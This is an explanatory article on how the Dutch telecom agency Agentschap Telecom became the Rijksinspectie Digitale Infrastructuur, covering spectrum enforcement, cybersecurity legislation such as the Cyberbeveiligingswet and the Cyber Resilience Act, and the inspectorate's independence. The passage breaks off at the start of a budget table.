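# From Agentschap Telecom to Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur: how the Dutch telecom agency became a digital inspectorate

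## Where did Agentschap Telecom come from, and what did it do?

The Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), in English the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure, supervises radio spectrum, telecom networks, the cybersecurity of essential services and the safety of connected products in the Netherlands. It belongs to the ministry responsible for economic affairs and has offices in Groningen and Amersfoort. It had about 424 full-time posts in 2023, according to its annual report for that year, *Netwerksamenwerking in een digitale infrastructuur*. Until the end of 2022 it was called Agentschap Telecom (AT).

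The word "authority" in the RDI's English name is a little misleading, because the RDI is a state inspectorate (rijksinspectie). Its inspectors work inside a ministry, and the minister answers to parliament for what they do. An independent authority has its own board, which decides cases without a minister's instructions. OPTA, the post and telecom regulator that started work in 1997, was an independent authority. Under the OPTA bill, printed in the Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's official publications, its board drew up its own rules of procedure, although the minister still had to approve them. AT's inspectors had no such board. In the *Wijziging van het Besluit aanwijzing toezichthouders Telecommunicatiewet* (2012), a decree published in the Staatscourant, the government gazette, the minister charged them with supervising the Telecommunications Act only as far as the minister's own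 powers reached.

OPTA and AT's predecessor both drew part of their income from fees, so funding does not distinguish the two models. The predecessor's fee schedule in the Staatscourant (1999) priced an hour of mobile monitoring with a professional direction finder at 292 guilders.

### From the PTT to Economic Affairs

The service began in 1927 as the Radio Controle Dienst (RCD, Radio Monitoring Service), a branch of the PTT, the state company that ran the post, telegraph and telephone. That date comes from *Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur*, Crypto Museum's online history of the organisation and its equipment. For the years up to 1975, it draws on Frans Kluiters's 1995 reference work on the Dutch security services and on the memories of a former officer, so its dates for that period deserve more caution than the later ones.

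During the war the German occupiers allowed the RCD to investigate only radio interference. Some of its staff, including Anton van Schendel, used the job as cover for moving secret radio sets around the country for the resistance. After the liberation in 1945, a new national security bureau, not the RCD, took on the Dutch hunt for clandestine transmitters. From 1947 the PTT shared this work with the security service in a joint unit, which took the name Bijzondere Radio Dienst (Special Radio Service) in 1952, with Van Schendel as its first chief. This unit listened for spies, while a civilian section pursued illegal broadcasters. According to offshoreradio.info (2023), heavy fines and sentences had curbed a surge of illegal stations by 1964, but officers still made many arrests that autumn, including those of four young electronics enthusiasts caught together in Amsterdam.

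In 1975 the PTT brought all of this back into a single service and revived the old name, RCD. The service's busiest years followed. According to Crypto Museum's summary of a 1986 television programme, the Netherlands had more than 10,000 pirates, over 60% of all those in Western Europe. The RCD had a receiver designed to track them down, the PAN-1000, which fitted inside an ordinary car and cost 160,000 guilders per unit.

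Official papers covering the years from 1989 largely confirm Crypto Museum's chronology, though some of its wording is loose. According to the Nationaal Archief's *EZ / DG Telecommunicatie en Post*, the history that accompanies the ministry's archive, the state company PTT became a public limited company on 1 January 1989. The state remained the owner, with a directorate of the Ministry of Transport exercising the shareholding, so Crypto Museum's word "privatized" is misleading. Two government committees had proposed the conversion earlier in the decade, when the cabinet wanted the state to do less. The new company kept its monopoly on the network but had to compete with ordinary shops in selling telephones and other equipment. Its public-law tasks, such as issuing licences, approving types of equipment and tracing illegal transmitters, went to the ministry. A firm that sells telephones should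 not decide whether its rivals' telephones may go on sale. The RCD moved with these tasks and became the Rijksdienst voor Radiocommunicatie (RDR, National Radiocommunications Service). The ministry's directorate dates from a decree of June 1988, slightly earlier than Crypto Museum says.

In 2001 the Ministry of Transport gathered its inspection and enforcement work into one transport inspectorate, and the RDR briefly became that body's Telecom division. Crypto Museum attributes this to an internal reorganisation. The division's list of fees for 2002, the *Regeling vergoedingen divisie Telecom IVW 2002* (Staatscourant, 2001), uses the new name.

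The government did give a reason for the 2002 transfer. The three parties forming a new cabinet had written in their coalition agreement that information technology mattered so much to society and economic development that it needed "an integrated policy approach". They therefore moved telecom policy and the relevant part of the transport inspectorate to the Ministry of Economic Affairs. The royal decree, the Staatsblad's *Besluit van 22 juli 2002, houdende de herindeling van de ministeriële taak* (2002), took effect from the day the cabinet entered office. The division called itself Agentschap Telecom from that day, but the ministers of Economic Affairs and Finance signed its founding decree, the Staatscourant's *Instellingsbesluit Agentschap Telecom* (2005), only three years later and backdated it. The decree also gave AT the formal status of an "agency". This status concerns bookkeeping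 (an agency keeps accounts of income and costs, much as a business does) and left the minister's responsibility unchanged.

### How the state shares out the spectrum

Two transmitters using the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so someone has to decide who may use which frequency. The Radio Regulations of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations organisation, first assign frequency bands to types of service internationally. According to the RDI, this is meant to prevent interference between neighbouring countries and to let manufacturers mass-produce equipment for a band they know most governments will use. Within those limits, the National Frequency Plan sets out what each band is for in the Netherlands.

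Under the Telecommunications Act, anyone who uses spectrum needs a licence unless their use is exempt. The minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, explained to parliament in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Frequentiebeleid* (2003) that an exemption is defensible only where nobody expects scarcity. Baby monitors, cordless telephones and wireless microphones are exempt as long as they keep to the technical rules. A device that transmits on the wrong frequency or with too much power loses the exemption, and its user then needs a licence. Ship radios and many business walkie-talkies are not exempt.

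When few people want a frequency band, issuing licences is a matter of paperwork. When some channels for telephone calls from aircraft became available in 1998, the RDR announced this in the Staatscourant (1998) and gave interested companies eight weeks to send an application and a business plan to Groningen. When demand exceeds supply, the state has to choose among applicants. In 2003 it awarded commercial radio licences by comparing the applicants' plans, and the new licences brought in about €323 million. Over four days in July 2023 it auctioned nine national radio packages, each made up of an FM and a digital licence running to 2035. No bidder could take more than three packages. One package was for news and one for Dutch-language music. The RDI reports proceeds of €152.8 million, but the winning bids in its table add up to €132.8 million.

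Once licences had been issued, much of AT's supervision consisted of taking measurements. When listeners complained early in 2003 that they could no longer receive public stations on their new frequencies, AT measured whether the transmitters were as strong as the plan required and found no clear fault. Visits to people's homes turned up radios that were badly adjusted or too imprecise for the newly crowded FM band.

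If the cause was an offence, AT could choose between two routes, which the public prosecutors described in an instruction in the Staatscourant (2002). The usual route was administrative, either a fine or an order that required the offender to pay if the offence recurred. The criminal route was for serious cases and for those where officers needed to seize equipment, which administrative law did not allow. An offender could not receive both an administrative and a criminal fine for the same offence, but could receive a criminal fine together with an order against repetition.

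The mobile licences of 2020 are a good example of what licence holders can be required to do in return. In July of that year, KPN, VodafoneZiggo and T-Mobile (now Odido) each won a block of the 700 MHz band, whose signals carry far and suit rural coverage. According to the telecom consultancy Cenerva, the licences required each operator to cover 98% of the surface area of every Dutch municipality from July 2022, with at least 8 megabits per second even at the edge of its network, rising to 10 in 2026. Because the rule counts land and applies to each municipality separately, an operator cannot meet it by serving only the towns where most people live, or by offsetting a gap in Drenthe with excellent coverage in Amsterdam.

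In August 2022 AT began taking its own measurements of coverage and speed, and it publishes the results. In 2023 it tested 20 municipalities and found that all three operators comfortably met the duty. However, KPN and VodafoneZiggo had by then received temporary waivers for a limited number of places. Cenerva doesn't explain why, and the RDI doesn't mention the waivers in its account of the 2023 checks. The waivers don't necessarily contradict the test results, since the country has more than 300 municipalities, but we can learn little from tests in 20 of them about the places where operators were struggling.

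### The campaign against the pirates

Etherflits ("ether flash"), the operation that AT opened against illegal FM stations in early 2003, is a good example of the old enforcement work. AT acted then because the government had just redrawn the whole FM band to make space for more commercial radio, and in a band so tightly packed, almost any unplanned transmitter disturbs a legal one. In Tilburg, for instance, a single local pirate turned out to be the cause of complaints about three national public stations.

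Crypto Museum cites a television news estimate that about 800 pirates were on the air in the east of the country. AT monitored the band day and night and sometimes reached a station within minutes. In the first few months it caught nearly 80 pirates, ten of them in one simultaneous raid, and imposed fines of $1,200 to $2,600, according to DIYmedia's *Dutch Pirate Police Launch Major Crackdown; FCC Enforcement Stats Skew Toward Thuggery* (2003), which is clearly sympathetic to the pirates. Penalties rose with each offence, from around €2,200 to 120 hours of community service and eventually prison. Officers also confiscated equipment. By the summer of 2003, they had taken everything from Radio Bloemfontein, a pirate station in the Frisian village of Kollum, 24 times.

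The pirates argued that they had a right to use part of the spectrum for free, and members of parliament asked whether the government could set a little aside. Brinkhorst refused because FM frequencies were scarce, some licensed stations had paid a great deal for theirs, and giving frequencies to people who had taken them without permission would expose the state to claims of unequal treatment. Members had pointed to New Zealand, which reserves a slice of FM for small stations under a general licence. Brinkhorst replied that those stations may use no more than half a watt, enough for a small village in good conditions, and that New Zealand had no national network of local public broadcasters to accommodate. The Netherlands had about 300 such broadcasters, and some former pirates had joined them.

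After a year of Etherflits, Brinkhorst (2004) told parliament in *Frequentiebeleid* that the operation had cut illegal use of the FM band by 62%. Brinkhorst did not explain how AT had measured this, and the figure covers only the period when AT was enforcing the rules most intensively. Illegal use continued after the operation. According to Radio World, AT later began fining the owners of land or buildings with an illegal antenna up to €45,000 without first sending a warning. Radio World put complaints about interference at roughly 1,200 a year. In 2018 the government was still defending fines of €10,000 and more in parliament. Its answer, in the Officiële bekendmakingen, cited the annoyance to listeners and the risk to aviation frequencies and to C2000, the emergency services' radio network.

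### Equipment, antennas and cables

Interference also comes from devices that people buy in good faith. Until April 2000 the Ministry of Transport tested each type of radio transmitter before it could go on sale, but bad equipment still reached the shops. According to Crypto Museum, the Dutch owned between 150,000 and 500,000 illegal cordless telephones around 1990, some of which interfered with air force radio traffic. Under the European rules that followed, the manufacturer or importer now declares that a product meets the requirements and puts the CE mark on it, and the state checks samples afterwards. Checking goods that are already on the market is called market surveillance, and a market surveillance authority can have a product corrected or withdrawn.

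AT did this for a far wider range of goods than radios, because the rules on interference cover anything electrical, including halogen lamps that make a nearby radio hum. Importers were responsible for a device's technical quality, while shops, which cannot test devices, only had to make sure the required marks and documents were present. Agentschap Telecom's *Staat van de Ether 2011* records that customs and the product safety authority helped with checks on imports. In 2023 the RDI reported that inverters, which convert a solar panel's current for the grid, regularly failed the interference requirements, and large numbers of solar installations had disturbed C2000. Cybersecurity requirements for radio equipment were later added to the same system.

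Two further tasks concern the physical network. One is the antenna register, a public record of antenna locations, which the RDI's *Telecommunicatie* page lists among its subjects. The other is overseeing digging. Before starting, anyone who excavates with a machine must report the work, obtain maps of the cables and pipes in the area, and locate them on site. Grid operators reported about 46,800 cases of damage for 2022. In more than half, the diggers had not properly located the cable or pipe, and in another 8,069 nobody had reported the work. The RDI has responded by inspecting trenches, especially those for fibre, and by also holding the companies that commission the digging to account.

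### The line between AT and the competition regulator

This work did not cover prices or the market power of KPN, the former telecom monopolist that grew out of the PTT. The Minister of Transport was a shareholder in KPN, and after liberalisation the state also had to oversee competition between KPN and its new rivals. The legislature created OPTA on 1 August 1997 to separate those two roles, as the cabinet later recalled in the Officiële bekendmakingen. OPTA oversaw competition until 2013, when it merged into the Autoriteit Consument & Markt (ACM), the general competition and consumer authority. The minister, and therefore AT, remained responsible for frequencies, equipment and interference.

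Some companies, such as messaging services that work without telephone numbers, therefore have two supervisors. In 2023 the RDI and the ACM agreed on a list of 34 providers that the ACM would write to as part of its own supervision. The RDI intervened with providers that had failed to report serious incidents on time, and all of them then did so.

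## How did cybersecurity and digital products enter its remit?

Agentschap Telecom was already supervising cybersecurity before it was renamed. The renaming decree, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Besluit van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2022), replaced the old name in the rules appointing inspectors for the Telecommunications Act, the 2018 act on network and information security, and the Dutch law implementing European cybersecurity certification. The agency had taken on these tasks one at a time, usually because a new EU law required each member state to have a supervisor. Most of the early work concerned how well organisations protected their own systems, and binding security rules for the devices people buy came later.

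### Telecom networks and trust services

The Telecommunications Act obliges providers to keep their phone and internet networks secure and available, to report security incidents with serious consequences, and to make lawful wiretapping possible. In 2025 the RDI checked a selection of fixed internet providers on all three duties. According to the RDI's annual report for that year, *Toekomstgericht toezicht in een wereld onder spanning*, inspectors sent the providers a questionnaire, read their documents and then visited the providers. They agreed improvements with them where necessary. The RDI called the first results positive but said providers had more to do to meet future legislation.

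Telecom providers reported 27 incidents to the RDI in 2025. After each one, the RDI looks at the provider's own analysis, and especially at what the provider is doing to prevent a repeat. The figure is a poor measure of how secure the networks are, because it counts only reported incidents and the RDI had already had to press some messaging services to report.

Trust services, a smaller field, include issuing electronic signatures, time-stamping documents and certifying that a website belongs to the company named on it. The EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014 governs them. A provider can ask the supervisor for "qualified" status, which the supervisor can later withdraw. A qualified electronic signature has the same legal force as a handwritten one. The RDI's *Jaarbericht 2022*, which covers the last year under the old name, lists trust services as part of the agency's work on digital resilience.

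### The 2018 act: energy and digital providers

The Wet beveiliging netwerk- en informatiesystemen (Wbni) of 2018 implemented the first EU directive on network security. It extended AT's remit well beyond telecom by making it the supervisor for energy, digital infrastructure and digital services. The energy sector ranged from oil refineries to electricity and gas distributors. Digital infrastructure included internet exchanges, where networks pass traffic to one another, and the organisations that keep domain names working.

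The government designated the providers of essential services, who then had to take appropriate security measures and report serious incidents. The inspectors usually examined one theme at a time. In 2023, the RDI looked at how electricity producers managed risk and whether companies in the energy sector were ready for a "black start", which means restarting a power station without electricity from the grid. The RDI also made a first inventory of security measures at more than 30 oil and gas organisations.

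In 2025, inspections focused on whether companies know what equipment they have. The RDI inspected 21 essential providers in energy and digital infrastructure and found no violations. It did find weaknesses in operational technology, the computers that control physical installations. Some companies kept their records partly by hand, and the records had gaps. Some old contracts with suppliers contained no concrete security requirements, and a few companies had no systematic way of updating outdated systems. The law required "appropriate" measures, a standard open enough that a company can meet it and still have real weaknesses.

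### The Cyberbeveiligingswet

The EU adopted NIS2, the successor to that first directive, in December 2022 and gave member states until October 2024 to turn it into national law. The Netherlands missed the deadline by almost two years. The Dutch Senate approved the Cyberbeveiligingswet (Cbw) on 7 July 2026, with entry into force set for 15 August 2026, according to Security Management's *Eerste Kamer stemt in met Cyberbeveiligingswet (Cbw)* (2026). The act replaces the Wbni (Hieke van Druten, *The Dutch Cybersecurity Act will enter into force on 15 August 2026*, 2026).

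The text of the act, the Staatsblad's *Cyberbeveiligingswet* (2026), divides the sectors among ministers, who appoint their own inspectors by decree. The table of sectors does not mention the RDI. The Minister of Economic Affairs is responsible for:

- digital infrastructure, which includes telecom;
- companies that manage IT for other businesses;
- digital providers such as online marketplaces and search engines;
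- space;
- post and couriers;
- makers of electronics, electrical equipment, machinery, motor vehicles and other means of transport;
- organisations that register domain names.

The RDI expected nine new sectors, which adds up only if some branches of manufacturing count separately. The act is less clear about energy. It assigns the sector to the Minister of Climate and Green Growth, while the RDI's own ministry has had "Climate" back in its name since February 2026. The RDI presumably keeps the energy companies it already supervised, since it describes the nine sectors as new.

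The biggest change is that most organisations no longer need to be designated to come under the act. A company in a listed sector is covered automatically if it is at least medium-sized, which generally means 50 or more employees. Telecom providers are covered whatever their size. The act calls the most important organisations "essential" and the rest "important".

Security Management put the number of organisations covered by the act at over 8,000 across all supervisors, and the RDI expected thousands of new ones for itself. An online test that the RDI developed with other government bodies yielded 34,000 usable sets of answers, and the act appeared to apply in 62% of them, or about 21,000. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because a company can take the test more than once, and companies that suspect the act applies to them are more likely to take it.

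The act requires at least a risk analysis, a plan for handling incidents, backups, supply chain security, staff training and a policy on encryption. The board has to approve the measures, and each board member must obtain a certificate showing that they have taken a course on cyber risk within two years. Board training, supplier risk and reporting procedures were the weak points in a second online test, a 40-question scan that 6,100 organisations completed in full.

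An organisation that discovers a significant incident must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The warning goes to both the organisation's supervisor and its response team, a group of specialists who help with the incident. Trust service providers must send the fuller notification within 24 hours if the incident affects their service.

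Besides fining an essential organisation, the supervisor can scan its systems for weaknesses, at the supervisor's expense, or order an independent audit, for which the organisation normally pays. It can also place an independent expert inside the organisation for a time to monitor compliance, at the organisation's expense, and make the organisation publish details of its offence. Repeated offences, failing to report a significant incident and obstructing an audit all count as serious. If the data protection authority has already fined an organisation for a data breach, the supervisor cannot fine it again for the same conduct.

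Only a minister can forbid an organisation to use a particular supplier in specified parts of its network because of the supplier's ties to a hostile state, and only if national security requires it. This power does not apply to telecom providers.

NIS2 does not apply to Bonaire, Sint Eustatius and Saba, the Dutch islands in the Caribbean. The government considered the full rules unworkable for such small communities, so it added security conditions to the concessions of the mobile networks there instead. The RDI supervises compliance with these conditions.

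### Certificates for secure products

The EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 introduced European certificates for the security of IT products and services. (*The Cybersecurity Act*, by the Dutch chamber of commerce KVK, covers a different law, the Cyberbeveiligingswet.) A manufacturer who wants a certificate asks a laboratory to test the product against a European scheme. As the national certification authority, the RDI admits the laboratories and certifying bodies and approves certificates at the highest level.

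This role involved no certificates for years. The minister had already appointed AT's inspectors when the renaming decree appeared, but in its report on 2022 the RDI still described its work as preparation. Member states agreed on the first scheme only in December 2023. In the first half of 2025 the RDI admitted two certifying bodies and seven laboratories, and in the second half it approved four certificates. It expected about 100 certificates at the highest level by the end of 2026. This looks ambitious, since at the end of 2025 it had approved only 30 further investigation plans.

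### From radio rules to the Cyber Resilience Act

Certification is largely voluntary. The first binding cybersecurity requirements for ordinary connected devices came through radio law, in the EU's Radio Equipment Directive. Since August 2025, the directive has required wireless devices that connect to the internet to avoid harming the network and, depending on what they do, to protect personal data and guard against fraud. The Netherlands has put the directive into its Telecommunications Act, so the RDI could add these requirements to the checks it already made on interference.

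The RDI's laboratory for connected devices had started testing products before the requirements applied. In its annual report for 2024, *Een veranderende digitale wereld vraagt om samenwerking*, the RDI wrote that many of the products it had examined, such as electric car charging points and smart door locks, fell short of the coming rules. Typical faults were insecure communication and weak passwords. The report does not give the number of products tested.

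The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) goes much further, covering nearly all hardware and software that connects to another device or a network, with or without a radio. It applies to smart televisions, password managers and the systems that control canal locks. It excludes software that companies offer purely as an online service, as well as medical devices, cars and aviation products, which have their own rules.

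The CRA became law in December 2024, but its duties start in stages. According to KVK's *New cyberlaws in 2026* (2026), manufacturers have had to report serious security problems since 11 September 2026, and the security requirements apply from 11 December 2027. From then on, a product may not go on sale with known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit, and its default settings must be secure. The manufacturer must provide free security updates for as long as people can reasonably be expected to use the product, and must state at the time of purchase when the updates will end. It must also keep a list of the product's software components so that it can tell whether a flaw in one of them affects the product.

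The CRA is an EU regulation, so it binds manufacturers directly, but the Netherlands still needs a law to appoint the supervisor and give it the power to fine. The Staatscourant published the bill and its explanation in *Advies Raad van State inzake het voorstel van wet* (2025). The Council of State, which advises on legislation, had no comments, and in December 2025 the minister asked the King to send the bill to the lower house. The bill names the minister as market surveillance authority, but according to the explanation, the RDI will do the work. The RDI would also register the private bodies that assess riskier products, while the national accreditation council would judge whether those bodies are competent.

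The government estimates that about 52,000 Dutch manufacturers and 12,000 importers and distributors will have to comply with the CRA. It derived these numbers from broad business categories and warns that they are imprecise. The European Commission expects the requirements to add €42,700 to the €140,000 cost of developing an average product. This is a large increase for a small firm, which is why the CRA allows small companies to submit simpler documentation.

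### One camera, from the shop to a sales ban

A Wi-Fi security camera that a Dutch company imports from outside the EU shows how these laws fit together. Before it goes on sale, the camera needs a CE mark under the radio rules, which now include cybersecurity requirements. The CRA takes over those cybersecurity requirements from December 2027. It classes security cameras as "important" products, so the manufacturer may assess its own camera only if it applies an approved European standard. Otherwise an outside body must assess it, or the camera needs a European certificate. A camera that connects only by cable is not radio equipment, so the current cybersecurity requirements do not cover it, but the CRA will.

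The RDI cannot test every camera and increasingly uses customs data to decide which products to check. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance allows inspectors to buy a sample, under a false name if necessary, test it in the laboratory and ask for the manufacturer's technical documents. At present they judge a camera's cybersecurity under the radio rules. For cameras covered by the CRA, they will also look at how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities after the sale.

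Suppose the camera accepts a weak password and lets strangers watch the video. Under the CRA, the RDI would order the manufacturer, importer or distributor to repair the fault, withdraw the camera from sale or recall it from customers by a set deadline. If the company missed the deadline, the RDI could ban the camera from the Dutch market. It would inform the European Commission and the other member states if the problem went beyond the Netherlands. The Dutch bill adds fines and orders under which a company pays for each further breach. Until the CRA's main duties begin, orders to correct or withdraw a product are based on the radio rules in the Telecommunications Act.

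The CRA's reporting rules already apply. If the manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the camera, it must give an early warning within 24 hours and more details within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reports go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national response team, which the government expected to be the National Cyber Security Centre. The RDI's task is to check that manufacturers comply.

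The camera's buyer may have duties too. If an energy company installs it at the gate of a power station, the Cyberbeveiligingswet requires the company to consider the security of its suppliers' products. One aim of the CRA is to make that easier, because a company can hardly secure its network if the cameras connected to it never receive updates.

### What the RDI found in parcels and on roofs

In the second quarter of 2025, the RDI joined a European Commission campaign on goods from very large online platforms. Over eleven days at Schiphol airport, its inspectors worked with customs and the product safety authority, mainly checking electronics and toys. A large share of the products failed. Some lacked documents, a Dutch manual or a correct CE mark, and the RDI also found technical faults that could cause fire or disrupt networks. It published no count of the products checked or rejected.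 Because the campaign concentrated on large platforms, its results can't be used to estimate how common such faults are in ordinary Dutch shops.

The RDI used the findings to improve the customs filters that pick out risky parcels. It is also seeking agreements with online platforms to quickly remove products that clearly break the rules. One of the largest Dutch webshops has said it wants to sign. Such agreements could achieve more than inspecting parcels one by one if platforms outside the EU also join, since the RDI sees most of the problems there.

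Solar equipment has caused trouble for longer. The RDI took part in a joint European investigation of it in 2025 and found that some products did not meet the requirements, again without publishing numbers. Before the NATO summit in The Hague that June, the RDI had interfering solar installations switched off within 1,500 metres of about ten essential antennas of the C2000 emergency network. They stayed off until shortly after the summit, which protected the network during the event but did not fix the installations.

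Those failures involved radio interference, which AT had always dealt with. Many solar installations are now also connected to the internet, so the same inverter can fail requirements on both interference and cybersecurity. The RDI had warned in its report on 2022 that charging points, heat pumps and solar systems needed more investment in cybersecurity.

### The Firmware Vulnerability Scanner

Testing a device's security takes longer than measuring its signal, because much of the risk lies in its firmware, the built-in software that makes it work. Existing tools can scan firmware automatically, but they often produce long reports of possible vulnerabilities, most of which are not critical. Inspectors then have to sort through them by hand.

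The RDI built an AI-based tool, the Firmware Vulnerability Scanner, to do this sorting. According to Dutch IT Channel's *RDI wint Toezichtprijs met slimme IoT-beveiligingsscanner*, the tool analyses the firmware of products such as thermostats and security cameras, picks out the most relevant vulnerabilities and ranks them by risk. It also shows exactly where each one is in the code, so an inspector can check the finding directly.

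In June 2026 the scanner won the Innovatieprijs Toezicht en Handhaving, a prize awarded every two years for innovation in supervision and enforcement, which had 35 entries. The jury said the scanner lets inspectors check more products in less time, but Dutch IT Channel gives no figures for the hours saved or the products checked. It also doesn't report how often the scanner ranks a dangerous flaw too low. That figure matters more, because the scanner saves time by setting most warnings aside, and a dangerous flaw could be among them.

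## What changed on 1 January 2023, and why?

By the end of 2022, Agentschap Telecom already had most of the tasks that its new name was meant to reflect. On 14 December, Micky Adriaansens, the Minister of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy, signed three sets of amendments, which took effect on 1 January 2023. They changed the organisation's name, its head's title and its staff structure, but added no supervisory power.

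### What the decrees did

The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Besluit van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat van 14 december* (2022) replaced the old name in ten sets of rules. Most of these appoint inspectors under acts on subjects such as telecommunications, mining, space activities and the hallmarking of precious metals. The inspectors' powers come from the acts themselves, which a ministerial decree cannot change. According to the explanatory note, the organisation kept its existing status as a state inspectorate with its own accounts.

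The decree even ended the inspectors' responsibility for the postal act of Bonaire, Sint Eustatius and Saba, because the competition regulator ACM supervises that act.

The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Regeling van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat van 14 december* (2022) did the same for 14 ministerial regulations, on subjects ranging from radio exams to sea fishing. The ministry normally publishes such changes two months before they take effect. This time it gave 12 days' notice, saying the change was technical and had no material consequences.

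The organisation changed more than its legal powers did. A second decree of the same name and date turned the "director-chief inspector" into an inspector-general and listed five directorates. Three deal with the substance of the work: Infrastructure, Equipment and Digital Resilience. Of the other two, one handles governance, legal affairs and communication, and the other handles staff and resources.

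Under the old rules, inspectors for most of the acts came from AT's supervision department. They now come from the three substantive directorates, each of which combines supervision with executive work such as licensing, according to the agency's slides in Groen (2022), *Platformoverleg VLW / Energie en Vloeistof*. One directorate can therefore follow a subject from licensing to inspection. The disadvantage is that the people who admit a company to the market now answer to the same director as those who check on it.

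The RDI still keeps some separation between sanctioning a company and deciding on objections to the sanction. Under its *Besluit ondermandaat, volmacht en machtiging Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur* (2022), a coordinating lawyer takes the original decision on a sanction. The manager of the legal team decides on objections and has no authority to take the original decision.

This internal decree was supposed to replace a similar one from 2020, but the inspector-general did not withdraw the old one until the RDI's *Besluit van de inspecteur-generaal van de Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur van 30 januari* (2026), with effect back to 1 January 2023. For three years, the official record contained two sets of signing powers, one of them for an agency that had since changed its name. The explanation accompanying the withdrawal mentions no dispute, and it looks like simple tidying up.

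### The reasons for the name

According to KIVI (2022), the Dutch engineers' society, Adriaansens announced the new name on 6 November 2022 at the agency's Amersfoort office, using a short "time travel" in virtual reality. That was a Sunday, an unlikely day for such a meeting, and no other source confirms the date. The trade magazine Computable reported on the presentation without dating it. The agency was using the name in its slides by 15 November, so the announcement probably came in the first half of the month.

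Adriaansens gave two reasons in the explanatory notes to the decrees. The first was that digital infrastructure had come to include much more than telecommunications, such as cloud services, secure data storage, and digital measuring and weighing. The second was that the agency's work had shifted towards supervision, which the name should make more prominent. Angeline van Dijk, who headed the organisation before and after the change, said at the announcement that digitalisation was necessary for economic development but also created new vulnerabilities.

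The idea of a broader role came before the new name. In 2020, DRIFT's study of the agency's future, *(Agentschap) Telecom in Transitie*, recommended that the agency take "a firm, broad role" in guarding the public interest and look for new partners.

Van Dijk went further than the minister in an interview with Computable (2023), saying that the organisation had dropped its sector approach and become a "horizontal" supervisor, one that works across all sectors. The energy transition is a good example, because a supervisor that dealt only with telecom companies would miss most of the work involved. The Equipment directorate checks smart meters and charging points, Infrastructure oversees the digging for heavier power cables, and Digital Resilience looks at the cybersecurity of the grid.

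The claim is only partly true. Rules for products, such as the Cyber Resilience Act, apply across sectors. But the Cyberbeveiligingswet still applies sector by sector, and the RDI refers in its plan for 2025–2029 to the sectors "assigned to us".

She also told Computable that AT had traditionally concentrated on compliance and enforcement, while the RDI acted more as a "maatschappelijk regisseur", roughly a coordinator on society's behalf. It would visit companies early and explain what the rules required. This is slightly at odds with the minister's wish to make supervision more prominent, unless guidance counts as supervision. Even then, it matters how often the RDI goes beyond guidance, which is hard for outsiders to judge. Van Dijk said it did impose measures but preferred not to publicise them, to avoid harming companies unnecessarily.

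### Is "digital infrastructure" the wider term?

Crypto Museum objects in a footnote that the new name makes no sense. In its view, "telecom" covers all telecommunication, while "digital infrastructure" covers only the digital part.

The objection is correct about which signals the RDI deals with. The RDI still licenses analogue FM stations, and its inspectors still trace interference whether the signal is digital or not. Even the minister's definition of digital infrastructure, given in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2023), includes the "physical, analogue" infrastructure underneath the networks.

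The objection fails because AT also had tasks outside telecom. Under its old name, it supervised the cybersecurity of gas distributors and the accuracy of petrol pumps. "Digital infrastructure" describes the first task well and the second rather badly, and neither name covers the agency's work on gold and silver hallmarks.

The minister's definition solves this by adding the cybersecurity of IT and energy companies, the safety of devices, measuring instruments and means of identification, which makes it close to a list of what the RDI does. It is also much wider than the term's meaning in the cybersecurity laws, where "digital infrastructure" is a single sector alongside energy. The new name better describes the tasks that were growing, but readers can't tell from it where the remit ends.

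### Independence inside a policy ministry

The RDI works closely with its ministry, which also makes digital policy. The ministry's Directorate-General for Economy and Digitalisation, which works on policy, writes the notes that advise the minister about the RDI. The ministry also funds the RDI to do policy work, including preparing and evaluating new policy. The RDI can therefore help shape rules that it later has to enforce.

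Several arrangements protect the RDI's judgement. All Dutch state inspectorates work under the Aanwijzingen inzake de rijksinspecties (Instructions on State Inspectorates), government rules meant to keep ministers from dictating what inspectors find. The RDI also sets its own priorities in a work programme that it draws up and publishes every year, as the minister told parliament in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2024). But the minister signs off the programme. An internal note, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Meerjarenplan 2025-2029 Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur* (2024), submitted it for approval three weeks before that letter.

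The RDI has no legal authority of its own in individual cases. Its officials sign decisions "on behalf of" the minister. Under Dutch administrative law, such a decision counts as the minister's own, and the minister may instruct officials on how to use this power.

Contact with parliament also runs through the minister. In April 2024 a parliamentary committee sent the minister a request for the RDI to join a round-table discussion on digital infrastructure. Civil servants asked for the minister's consent in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Akkoord gevraagd op deelname van Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur aan rondetafelgesprek Tweede Kamer* (2024). They advised agreeing, so there was little conflict, but needing permission to speak to parliament limits the RDI's independence.

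The ministry nevertheless calls the RDI "an independent supervisor", for example in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Jaarbericht Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur 2025* (2026), a note on the annual report. The word is accurate in the sense that inspectors form their own judgement, but the RDI is not outside the minister's control. Van Dijk seems to have wanted stronger protection for its independence. In her foreword to the RDI's *Staan voor een veilige en weerbare digitale infrastructuur* (2023), the annual plan for that year, she called an independent position "of the very greatest importance" and wrote of securing it in law. A government can change the Instructions without an act of parliament.

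### Staff and money

Most of the growth in staff came before the new name. The organisation had 237 full-time posts in 2013 and 391 on 1 January 2023, an increase of almost two thirds. The annual plan attributes the increase to new telecom legislation and to society's rising demands on telecommunications.

The RDI's later plan gives 424 posts for 2023. The two figures are compatible if 424 is the end-of-year number, and Computable's estimate of about 430 by then supports that reading. Growth has since been faster than the RDI expected. Early in 2023 it forecast 450 posts for 2028, but in October 2024 it planned for 497 in 2025 and 513 in 2029, mainly because of NIS2 and a related directive on the resilience of critical organisations.

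The budget rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025. These are the RDI's planned figures, in millions of euros:

| Source of income | 2023 | 2025 |
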